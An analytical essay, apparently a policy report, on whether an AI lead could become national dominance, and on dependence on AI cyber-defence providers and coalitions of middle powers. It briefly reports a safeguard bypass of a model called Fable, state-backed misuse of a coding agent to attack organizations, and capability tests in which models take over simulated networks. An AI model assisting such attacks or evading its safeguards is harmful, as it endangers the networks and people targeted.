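Thirty percent is speculative, and no large economy has grown that fast for 20 years. RAND used a growth model to estimate that embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the leader grew by 6.8 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, the leader would need about 30 years to reach half of world output, which would give the others much more time to catch up.

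### When a lead feeds itself

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modeled whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence would fade or grow. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and other capital they have accumulated.

Several feedback loops can widen these gaps. Using AI widely produces experience and data that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Higher income pays for more chips and data centers, which allow even more use. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it.

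In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over. Write *x* for the gap in technology and *z* for the gap in use:

yearly change in *x* = *βz* − *ax*

yearly change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, *ρ* is how strongly better technology widens use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the follower closes each gap. The gaps keep widening if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. Suppose the follower closes a fifth of each gap every year, so *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a small lead grows.

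A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can protect the lead if the leader can build hardware faster than the follower. Suppose *β* is still 0.3 and the gap in hardware also closes by a fifth every year. By Sytsma's condition, the lead then grows only if the leader puts more than about 8 percent of its output into AI hardware each year. Sytsma treats 10 percent as a wartime level of effort and estimates the current figure, based on global spending on cloud computing, at a few tenths of a percent.

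If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, *a* becomes negative. The technology gap then widens by itself, and the follower can't rely on copying to catch up.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In 2,024 runs, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of all runs. In the rest, the lead kept growing slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

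These proportions depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The technology gap's feedback on itself ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, which means about five eighths of the runs assumed that AI progress reinforces itself. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one. The model therefore gives good reason to think that extreme economic dominance depends mostly on whether AI speeds up its own development, but it doesn't show whether AI will do so.

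The cause of the gap also affects whether the follower can stop it. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer and then restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. But a follower that is five times poorer may not be able to impose them unless it controls something the leader needs.

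### Why half of world output matters

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, argues that AI could let an economy turn output into more labor by building robot workers that build more robot workers, so a bigger economy would grow faster. For example, if an economy of size 50 grows by 10 percent a year, one of size 25 grows by only 5 percent, and the larger one's share keeps rising. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

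Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading with everyone else, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have more than half, and the United States alone might reach that level through its lead in AI, much as Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

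No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But a leader with 60 percent of world output would keep that share even if cutting off trade reduced every country's output by two thirds. It could also threaten to cut off trade unless other countries accepted terms that preserved its lead.

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, and the companies would have strong reasons to resist. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. A German factory that used American AI to build robots would end up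 with the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them.

Followers can also gain a lot from trade. If several American AI companies compete for the German factory's business, the factory may keep most of the profit. If only one company offers help, it can charge nearly everything that help is worth. Sytsma's model has no explicit trade in goods or AI services, so it leaves out this benefit to followers.

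Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks an alliance trying to outgrow its authoritarian rivals is most likely to make that effort, and it sees existing export controls on AI chips as a first step. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

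### Buying, supplying and claiming

A rich enough leader might buy assets that it could otherwise get only by conquest. But a Forethought essay puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year would buy only a small part of it. Governments can also forbid foreign purchases, as many already do for defense companies. If a company instead built its own machines, starting with $1 trillion worth and doubling them every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. The essay estimates one doubling a year just after human-level AI, at which rate this would take nine years, though according to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible than the essay first assumed.

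Dominating by controlling supplies is less speculative. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of the top machine learning researchers. Most other countries will therefore have to get advanced AI from one of the two.

How much power this gives a supplier depends on the alternatives. Suppose losing American AI with no replacement would cost a country 10 percent of its output, but switching to Chinese AI would cost only 2 percent. The United States couldn't demand concessions worth more than 2 percent, because the country would switch instead. If the two suppliers acted together, or if one fell far behind, the limit would rise to 10 percent. Two competing suppliers therefore leave other countries much freer than one would, even if those countries can't build comparable AI themselves.

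Leaders depend on followers too. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This dependence gives the supplier little leverage. China could withhold future versions, but companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

Space is the most speculative route. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim far more than 60 percent of that energy if it got there first. Even if each country claimed only in proportion to its output, the claims could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually run out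 of new technologies to discover, and others would then catch up unless it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy.

This argument is about what physics allows, and no country is close to testing it. It also depends on the offense-defense balance, because a claim in space is worth little if rivals can ignore it. A leader that wants to keep 90 percent of the sun's energy must be able to protect its equipment or stop rivals from building their own.

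### Influencing opinion abroad

A leader might also get its way by changing what people in other countries want. If a country's referendum on joining the leader's alliance would fail by 48 percent to 52, the leader only has to change the minds of slightly more than 2 percent of voters. It would leave the country's army and power grid untouched, and the result would be legal.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists five ways that advanced AI could shift power between the United States and China: influence over the global information environment, economic growth, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects at home and abroad. The report calls its method "informed speculation", which is also a fair description of the information route as a whole. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists AI's ability to predict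 and shape people's behavior as one of the main open technical questions.

Winning one vote is also much easier than governing by persuasion. The leader would have to keep winning while its rivals and the country's own politicians used AI to argue back. An assistant that millions of people consult every day might have a more lasting influence than a propaganda campaign, but people could switch if they noticed that it favored a foreign government.

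Buterin would treat persuasion as an attack, since he considers tools that help the public judge what is true to be defensive. That is reasonable for lies and fake accounts. But if honest advertising and cheap exports also count as attacks, the claim that the offense-defense balance determines who holds power becomes true by definition.

### Why better AI may not become power

CNAS argues that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." A state would have to apply the AI to specific, valuable tasks, and the AI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI that designs a better nuclear reactor adds nothing to national power while the reactor lacks a permit. An AI that can do a clerk's job also adds nothing if running it costs more than employing the clerk.

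Organizations may also be slow to use the AI they have. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to being offered a feast: "If your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." This weakens the case that whoever has the best model would win quickly, since a follower that uses adequate AI throughout its economy could gain more than a leader that barely uses its own. But AI that can do the work of managers and engineers might speed up adoption.

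CNAS advises the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which also suggests that a lead might not last. Similarly, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects whoever leads in superintelligence to dominate, thought China could steal American algorithms or finished models and then build more power plants and data centers than the United States. He made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

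Physical production is harder to speed up than software. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Over eight years, doubling every year gives a 256-fold improvement, while doubling every four years gives a fourfold one. The essay still predicts that robots that build robots will eventually transform the economy, but later and more slowly than AI transforms research.

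The country with the best AI may not have the most robots either. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had more than 2 million in use, according to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*. Japan, the second-largest market, had about 450,000 in use. The United States might therefore get less growth from a better model than China gets from a slightly worse one running in far more factories.

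### Does the balance return in the end?

A large enough economic lead can become a military one. In ChinaTalk's *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls economic power "the most fungible aspect of power" because states can convert it into military strength. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen quickly. He thinks robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones, enough to overwhelm a poorer rival even without better technology.

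His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, so the war is better evidence that superior technology can defeat a large force than that large forces win.

The growth example shows how long defenses might hold. If a country with 5 percent of world output grows by 3 percent a year and spends the same share of its output on its military as the leader does, the leader can outspend it five to one at first. If a successful attack requires ten times the defender's spending, the country is safe initially but becomes vulnerable after three years. If an attack requires a hundred times as much, the country is safe for about 13 years. Making defense ten times cheaper relative to attack therefore protects the country for only about ten more years.

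Saturation would protect the country for longer, however rich the leader became, unless the leader developed weapons those defenses couldn't stop. The country would still have to afford full coverage and keep it up to date. A nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike might also let the country withstand a much richer rival.

The leader needs defenses too, because peaceful growth can provoke an attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that a permanently lagging state has little reason to strike if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a much stronger reason if they would suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. If data centers and robot factories are easy to destroy, the leader may not get the 10 or 20 years that the growth example requires.

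A country with secure defenses can also refuse bad terms. Suppose a country would have an income of 100 if it traded freely with the leader and 80 if they didn't trade at all. If the leader can't hurt it by force, the country can reject any deal that leaves it with less than 80. If the leader could cut its income to 30 by attacking, the country might have to accept a deal that left it with 31. Strong defenses therefore limit how much a richer country can demand, even though they don't narrow the gap in wealth.

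That protection can shrink without an attack. If the country relies on the leader's AI for ten years and stops training its own engineers, its income without trade might fall from 80 to 50, and the leader could then demand much more.

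## Does buying protection from AI providers concentrate power?

Buying protection from AI providers concentrates power if only a few of them can supply it and their customers can't quickly replace it. Power can then move to whoever sells the defense even if defense beats attack almost everywhere, as in Buterin's example of email. How much this concentrates power with AI depends on how much better or cheaper a large provider is than a small one, and on what customers could use instead.

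### Why large providers have an advantage

A provider pays only once to find a flaw, however many of its customers use the software. Suppose a thorough audit of a widely used program costs $10 million. Each client's share would be $1 million if the provider had 10 clients, but only $1,000 if it had 10,000. A provider with 10,000 clients could charge them $1,500 each and keep $5 million. A newcomer that repeated the audit and matched that price would need about 6,700 clients to break even, and the established provider could cut its price as soon as clients began to leave.

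Large providers also see more attacks. Suppose criminals try a new method on one randomly chosen organization after another. A provider that guards 1 percent of all organizations has an 18 percent chance of seeing the method among the first 20 targets. One that guards 30 percent has a 99.9 percent chance, and can then warn its other clients. Guarding 60 percent would barely raise that chance, so this advantage hurts small providers but leaves room for several large ones.

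The strongest models are also scarce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and will cost one to three billion by late 2027. Most security companies will therefore have to rent the strongest models from other companies.

### Security as a spending contest

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), the writer Drew Breunig argued that defenders now have to outspend attackers on AI. He drew on a test of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AISI had asked several models to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the only model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies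 charge for, and cost about $12,500. The models were still making progress when the budget ran out.

Breunig concluded that a defender has to spend more tokens finding ways into a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work, in which computers compete to add entries to a cryptocurrency's records and the one that does the most calculation is most likely to win. Cheaper AI wouldn't change the result, because attackers would pay less too. At the prices Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for a later version, 100 million tokens cost at most $4,000.

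Breunig thought this made shared open-source software more valuable, since many companies could pay to test the same code. He also noted that attackers would spend more on such a target. Suppose breaking into one company earns $50,000, and each of 10,000 companies can spend $1,000 on testing. If each company has its own program, an attacker who spends up to the full value of a break-in outspends the company fifty to one. If all 10,000 use the same program, they can spend $10 million together, but a flaw in it could be worth $500 million, so the ratio is the same.

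Sharing helps if somebody notices the attack and fixes the flaw early. If the fix reaches everyone after 100 break-ins, the flaw is worth only $5 million to an attacker, and the $10 million pool is more than any profit-seeking attacker would spend. A provider that watches thousands of networks and can update them all overnight is in the best position to catch and fix flaws early. If it also owns the model, it pays only for the computing power rather than the listed price.

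The programmer who blogs as antirez replied that proof of work is the wrong comparison. A proof-of-work puzzle can always be solved with enough computation, but a model that can't understand a flaw will never find it, however many times it is run. His example was a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when three separate mistakes combine. When he tried weaker models, they sometimes reported one of the mistakes but didn't understand how the three fit together. He expected better models, and faster access to them, to matter more than spending.

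The test Breunig used can't settle this because it measured how far models got through a weakly defended network, which tells us little about the cost of finding the last few flaws in a well-tested program. Antirez's account seems more plausible for such programs, and it matches the earlier example of 30 flaws that only the leader's AI can find. The disagreement matters for weak actors, such as a poor hospital. A grant could protect the hospital if Breunig is right, but if antirez is right, it needs the consent of whoever controls the best model.

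### Who gets to use Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike among them. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

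This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. Someone who uses a partner's web browser benefits from the fixes without having access to Mythos. But a hospital that runs custom software gets no such fixes for it unless the hospital has access too, and a security company outside the program has to use a weaker model to compete with CrowdStrike. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations, though it expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

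Access has widened since then. In June, Anthropic released Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but blocks or limits dangerous uses. Security teams can now apply for fewer restrictions through a verification program, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Britain's plan for a national shield

Britain wants the state to organize some of this protection. Its Cyber Shield would use "red" AI agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agents would work across government networks and critical infrastructure. Some of the automated scanning already exists, but no system can yet make repairs fully autonomously. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said in May that the system would be operational within five years, according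 to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The more detailed plan in July gave no timeline.

Early results are encouraging. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier AI helped the government find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. In October, the government gave £60 million to Cyber Shield and £70 million to a center that will search for flaws across the economy.

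Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* doubted that the rest would go as smoothly. Many essential organizations run old systems that they can't update at machine speed, and public bodies may not be able to afford the AI year after year. One specialist asked whether anyone would act on what the scanners found, which is a fair question because few of the flaws reported through Glasswing had fixes by November. Another said that weak passwords and configuration mistakes lead to more breaches than the sophisticated attacks the shield is meant to stop.

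The plan gives each organization authority over the agents on its own systems, which limits how much control the government gains. But it also includes automatic nationwide blocking of malicious websites, and whoever maintains that list could misuse it. The shield also depends on foreign companies. The NCSC calls it "sovereign" but says it can't build it without partners that include frontier AI companies. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

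### Nineteen days without Fable

A government order can quickly end access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a license. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration showed.

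Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented, because the department's published opinions had held since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

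The withdrawal was too short to show how much defenders depended on these models, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Flaws that Mythos had already helped fix stayed fixed. A cutoff does more damage the longer it lasts and the faster the software changes. If updates add ten flaws a month that only Mythos can find, about six would go undetected in a 19-day cutoff and 120 in a year-long one.

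The episode gave the US government more power over Anthropic as well as over foreign customers. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the company agreed to let federal authorities test its future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. A country that buys protection from an American company therefore also relies on the American government.

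### When a protector can raise its price

Historians have long described states as sellers of protection. In *Profits from Power*, Lane analyzed the prosperity of sixteenth-century Venice partly through what he called protection rent, the extra profit that merchants make when they pay less for protection than their competitors do. If two merchants have the same revenue and the same other costs, but one pays 10 for protection and the other pays 20, the first earns 10 more. The first merchant keeps that extra 10 only as long as the protector doesn't raise its price.

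The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defined a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it." AI companies only partly fit this definition. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations, so the company's products create some of the danger that its other products reduce. But Anthropic doesn't threaten to attack those who refuse to buy, and it expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months regardless of what it did. A government that hacks other countries and decides whether they can use the best defensive AI fits the definition better.

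In a model by Skaperdas, a ruler with a monopoly on protection collects tribute from producers, and the amount depends on how well each side can fight. An AI company's customers don't have to fight it, and the most it can charge them depends on their alternatives. Some countries, for example, can switch between American and Chinese AI. Suppose a water utility expects attacks to cost it $5 million a year without AI protection and $0.2 million with the best available.

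| What the utility could do instead | Yearly cost of doing that | Most the best provider can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Go without AI protection | $5 million in losses | $4.8 million |
| Run a free open-weight model | $1 million in losses and $0.3 million to run it | $1.1 million |
| Buy equally good protection from a rival for $0.4 million | $0.2 million in losses and the $0.4 million fee | $0.4 million |

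A protector can ask for obedience instead of money. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in disputes over taxes or content moderation. Governments have already attached political conditions to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for access to American technology through a partnership.

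Such demands work best when the protector can punish one customer without hurting the others. In June, the United States couldn't do this, so its order against foreigners also cut off Americans. Programs that verify each customer make misuse harder, but they also make it easier to cut off a single country. A customer is in an even weaker position if it can't replace the lost protection before attackers notice the gap.

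Repeated threats drive customers away, though. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to GPS, which the United States could deny to other countries in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Russia also revived its own system, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Building a leading AI model is harder than building a navigation system because it takes scarce expertise and the cost keeps rising.

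### What customers can fall back on

Competition between providers holds down the price but may not protect customers from political demands. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model too, so a bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can go elsewhere. But both companies are American, so a customer worried about demands from the US government needs a supplier outside that government's reach. On the day in June when the government let some organizations resume using Mythos, OpenAI said it was limiting its own new release to trusted partners at the government's request.

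Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative, since customers keep the copies they download. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers also tried the models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

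Mythos had taken over a network of the same length in 3 of 10 attempts in April, so an open model came fairly close to that result within about three months, though the closed models had improved by then. For sorting alerts or deciding which fixes to install first, a model a few months behind is often good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running such models for a government's sensitive systems costs between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars, which many countries can afford. They advise keeping copies of the models, since the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese ones and China could stop releasing them, but attackers can keep copies too.

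A published fix for open-source software creates even less dependence. Anyone can install it, and nobody has to pay for the same discovery again. This removes much of the large provider's advantage in the $10 million example, provided that someone pays for the first audit. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to benefit most where software is easy to check and update, as in phones and browsers. Cars, electrical transformers and factory equipment are harder to fix. The essay recommends putting them behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls, so their owners may still need a continuing service.

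Formally verified software comes closest to protection that a customer can buy once. Its developers write a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires, and a computer checks the proof. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. If the specification rules out a kind of flaw, even a better AI can't find one, and the proof remains valid if the supplier goes out of business. But the developers have to update the proof whenever they change the program, and most software is far larger than seL4. The proof also doesn't cover weak passwords or badly configured networks, but an organization can fix those without advanced AI.

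## Can weaker actors protect themselves by pooling defenses?

Weaker actors can protect themselves by pooling defenses if their contributions add up and the coalition holds together. Ten countries that each have a tenth of the leader's strength can together match the leader at some tasks. At other tasks, the coalition is only as strong as its strongest member, or even its weakest.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways in which separate efforts can produce a shared benefit. The benefit may depend on the sum of the efforts, on the smallest or on the largest. Suppose the leader has a strength of 100 and ten allies have a combined strength of 100: one has 19, eight have 10 each and one has 1.

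| What counts | Allies' strength if each works alone | Allies' strength if they move resources to where they help most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 100 | 100 | Computing power, interceptors |
| The weakest member | 1 | 10 | A shared network |
| The best member | 19 | 100 | Finding a flaw, designing a vaccine |

How much allies gain by pooling defenses depends on the type of defense. They can combine their computing power because a data center in one country can scan software for another. They can pool missile interceptors only if they can move them in time, since interceptors in Japan don't protect Poland. On a shared network, an attacker who breaks into the weakest ally can read whatever the others have shared with it. The most capable ally matters most for finding software flaws, because once one ally finds a flaw in a common program and someone writes a fix, all of them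 can install it. Similarly, one good laboratory can design a vaccine for everyone, but the number of doses depends on all the allies' factories.

Moving resources between allies makes a large difference when their defense depends on the best or weakest member. If the allies run ten separate AI laboratories, the best has a strength of 19. Putting everything into one laboratory could in theory raise that to 100, though merging ten mediocre laboratories is unlikely to work that well. The allies can also shift resources to their weaker members until all ten have a strength of 10. Both steps require governments to spend money outside their own countries.

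### Letting others pay

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the standard account of why allies contribute too little. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defense on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they form an alliance and each benefits from the other's forces, Big Atlantis still wants a total of 10. Little Atlantis already gets more than the 4 it would have bought, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 10. In this simplest version of the model, the alliance has 10 units of defense instead of the 14 the two countries would have bought separately.

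NATO's budgets for 1964 partly fit the prediction that members with larger economies spend a larger share of them on defense. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product, Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal, an exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, and it was using troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that countries contribute more when their forces also serve their own purposes.

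Later studies found less free-riding. According to *Net spills among NATO allies*, Josh Alley examined 204 alliances from 1919 to 2007 and found little evidence of it. Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley did research, suggests that allies may bargain over contributions or share the benefits less fully than the theory assumes. Pedersen and Ohrt found that the size of NATO members' economies did not determine the share they spent on defense between 2009 and 2019. Small members still let others pay, but less than expected, because some benefits went only to contributors.

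The way allies' efforts combine also affects how tempting it is to free-ride. If protection depends on the weakest member's effort, an ally that does less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, but if it depends on the best member's effort, an ally loses nothing by stopping work once another is ahead. Hirshleifer therefore expected free-riding to be mildest in the weakest-link case and worst in the best-shot case, and Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. This is a problem for a coalition that needs one excellent AI laboratory. Each government has a stronger reason to fund data centers at home, which also serve its own hospitals and companies, than a joint laboratory in another country.

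A coalition can reduce free-riding by refusing to share its AI model with countries that didn't pay, but it can't stop those countries from installing a software fix once it is published.

### The historical record

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that states will unite against any state that threatens to dominate them, a response they call balancing. Most of their evidence came from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested the idea in *The Balance of Power in World History* with eight case studies from other places and periods, including Assyria, ancient India, China before its unification and the rise of Rome. The contributors asked whether one state came to dominate, meaning it effectively controlled other states' foreign policy. They also looked for attempts to prevent this by forming alliances, building up militaries or copying the strongest state's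 methods.

The result was domination by one state "over and over again." The editors give several reasons balancing can fail. States far from the danger leave the fighting to those nearby. Others join the strongest state to share its gains or avoid destruction. Local rivals won't cooperate, and the rising state can buy off some opponents while it attacks the rest. Governments may also disagree about which state is the threat, and resisting one can help another. For example, a European effort to weaken America's lead in AI might mainly benefit China.

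This history is strong evidence that coalitions do not form automatically. It is weaker evidence about how a leader in AI would fare, because ancient conquerors gained strength by seizing farmland, and few governments today expect to be annexed. Distance also protected some ancient states for a while, whereas a cyberattack can reach any networked country. This makes it riskier for a country to leave resistance to others, but it also leaves no country on an obvious front line, where it would have to act first.

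Walt argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats, not just strength. In his theory, a state seems more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack or appears aggressive. This helps explain why countries such as Japan haven't united against the United States despite its far greater strength. The theory also links alliances to the offense-defense balance, since AI that makes attack easier should make its owner seem more threatening.

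Kaufman and colleagues don't call it balancing when a country allies with the strongest state against a more threatening neighbor, because the alliance doesn't stop the strongest state from dominating. If Japan sides with the United States because it fears China, it may be acting sensibly while making American dominance more likely. A leader that seems friendly could therefore gain overwhelming power before anyone organizes against it.

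### Picking off members one at a time

A leader can break up a coalition by outbidding it for only some of its members. Suppose ten countries plan a joint AI project that costs $100 billion and is worth $30 billion to each of them. Each can afford at most $12 billion. If all ten join, each pays $10 billion and comes out $20 billion ahead. If two leave, the other eight can raise only $96 billion and the project fails.

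The leader could persuade one country to leave by offering it slightly more than $20 billion in investment or cheap access to AI. The remaining nine would then pay about $11.1 billion each and gain $18.9 billion, so the leader could persuade a second to leave by offering slightly more than $18.9 billion. For about $39 billion, the leader could destroy a project worth $200 billion to its members without offering the other eight anything.

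In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects the United States to try to lure members out of a coalition that pools its defenses. It might offer Britain huge data centers and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. He also thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join reliably, partly because they need American security guarantees. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and data centers at the start, with no way to take them back if they leave. For example, a country that would otherwise leave for $20 billion would demand about $30 billion if leaving meant forfeiting a $10 billion payment. Governments may be reluctant to sign such a contract, though, because it would make leaving so expensive.

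Some countries may prefer to join the leader from the start. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The United States already has a group for such partners, Pax Silica. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that the United States announced initiatives to expand the group in June 2026. At the time, a US order was keeping Fable offline. The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American AI laboratories would lead to further capture. The June order supports that warning, but a country that refuses American AI also gives up its benefits.

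### Shared warnings and promises of help

Sharing information about cyberattacks is the easiest form of pooling, because it costs little and every member's observations add to the total. Countries gain from it just as large security providers do. If attackers choose targets at random, a country with 2 percent of the world's organizations has a 33 percent chance of seeing a new method among the first 20 targets, while ten such countries that share what they see have a 99 percent chance. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. (Middle powers are countries such as Canada, France and Japan, which have substantial resources but can't match the United States or China.) Shared warnings help much less if a leader in AI saves an undisclosed software flaw for one attack on one military network,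 because nobody sees the method until the attack has succeeded.

Allies can also promise to respond together. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its commitment to mutual defense, and in 2021 that a series of smaller attacks might count as one large attack. The second statement partly addresses salami-slicing, since it lets members respond to the whole series. But NATO decides case by case, and an attacker can't be sure where the threshold is. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in 2022, Albania considered invoking the commitment but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

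These promises do little against an American AI leader, because the United States is NATO's strongest member. Europeans who feared American coercion would have to rely on the European Union's separate mutual-assistance clause, and on armed forces that depend heavily on American equipment.

### Joint AI projects

So far, joint AI projects among middle powers have been small. Laboratories and cloud companies in several countries pooled computing power for Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland, according to *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025). *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes a wider effort to build alternatives to American and Chinese systems, including a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (AGSI, 2026) proposes that European countries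 expand their capacity by using data centers in the Gulf. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) finds growing interest in cooperation and argues that Britain should encourage it.

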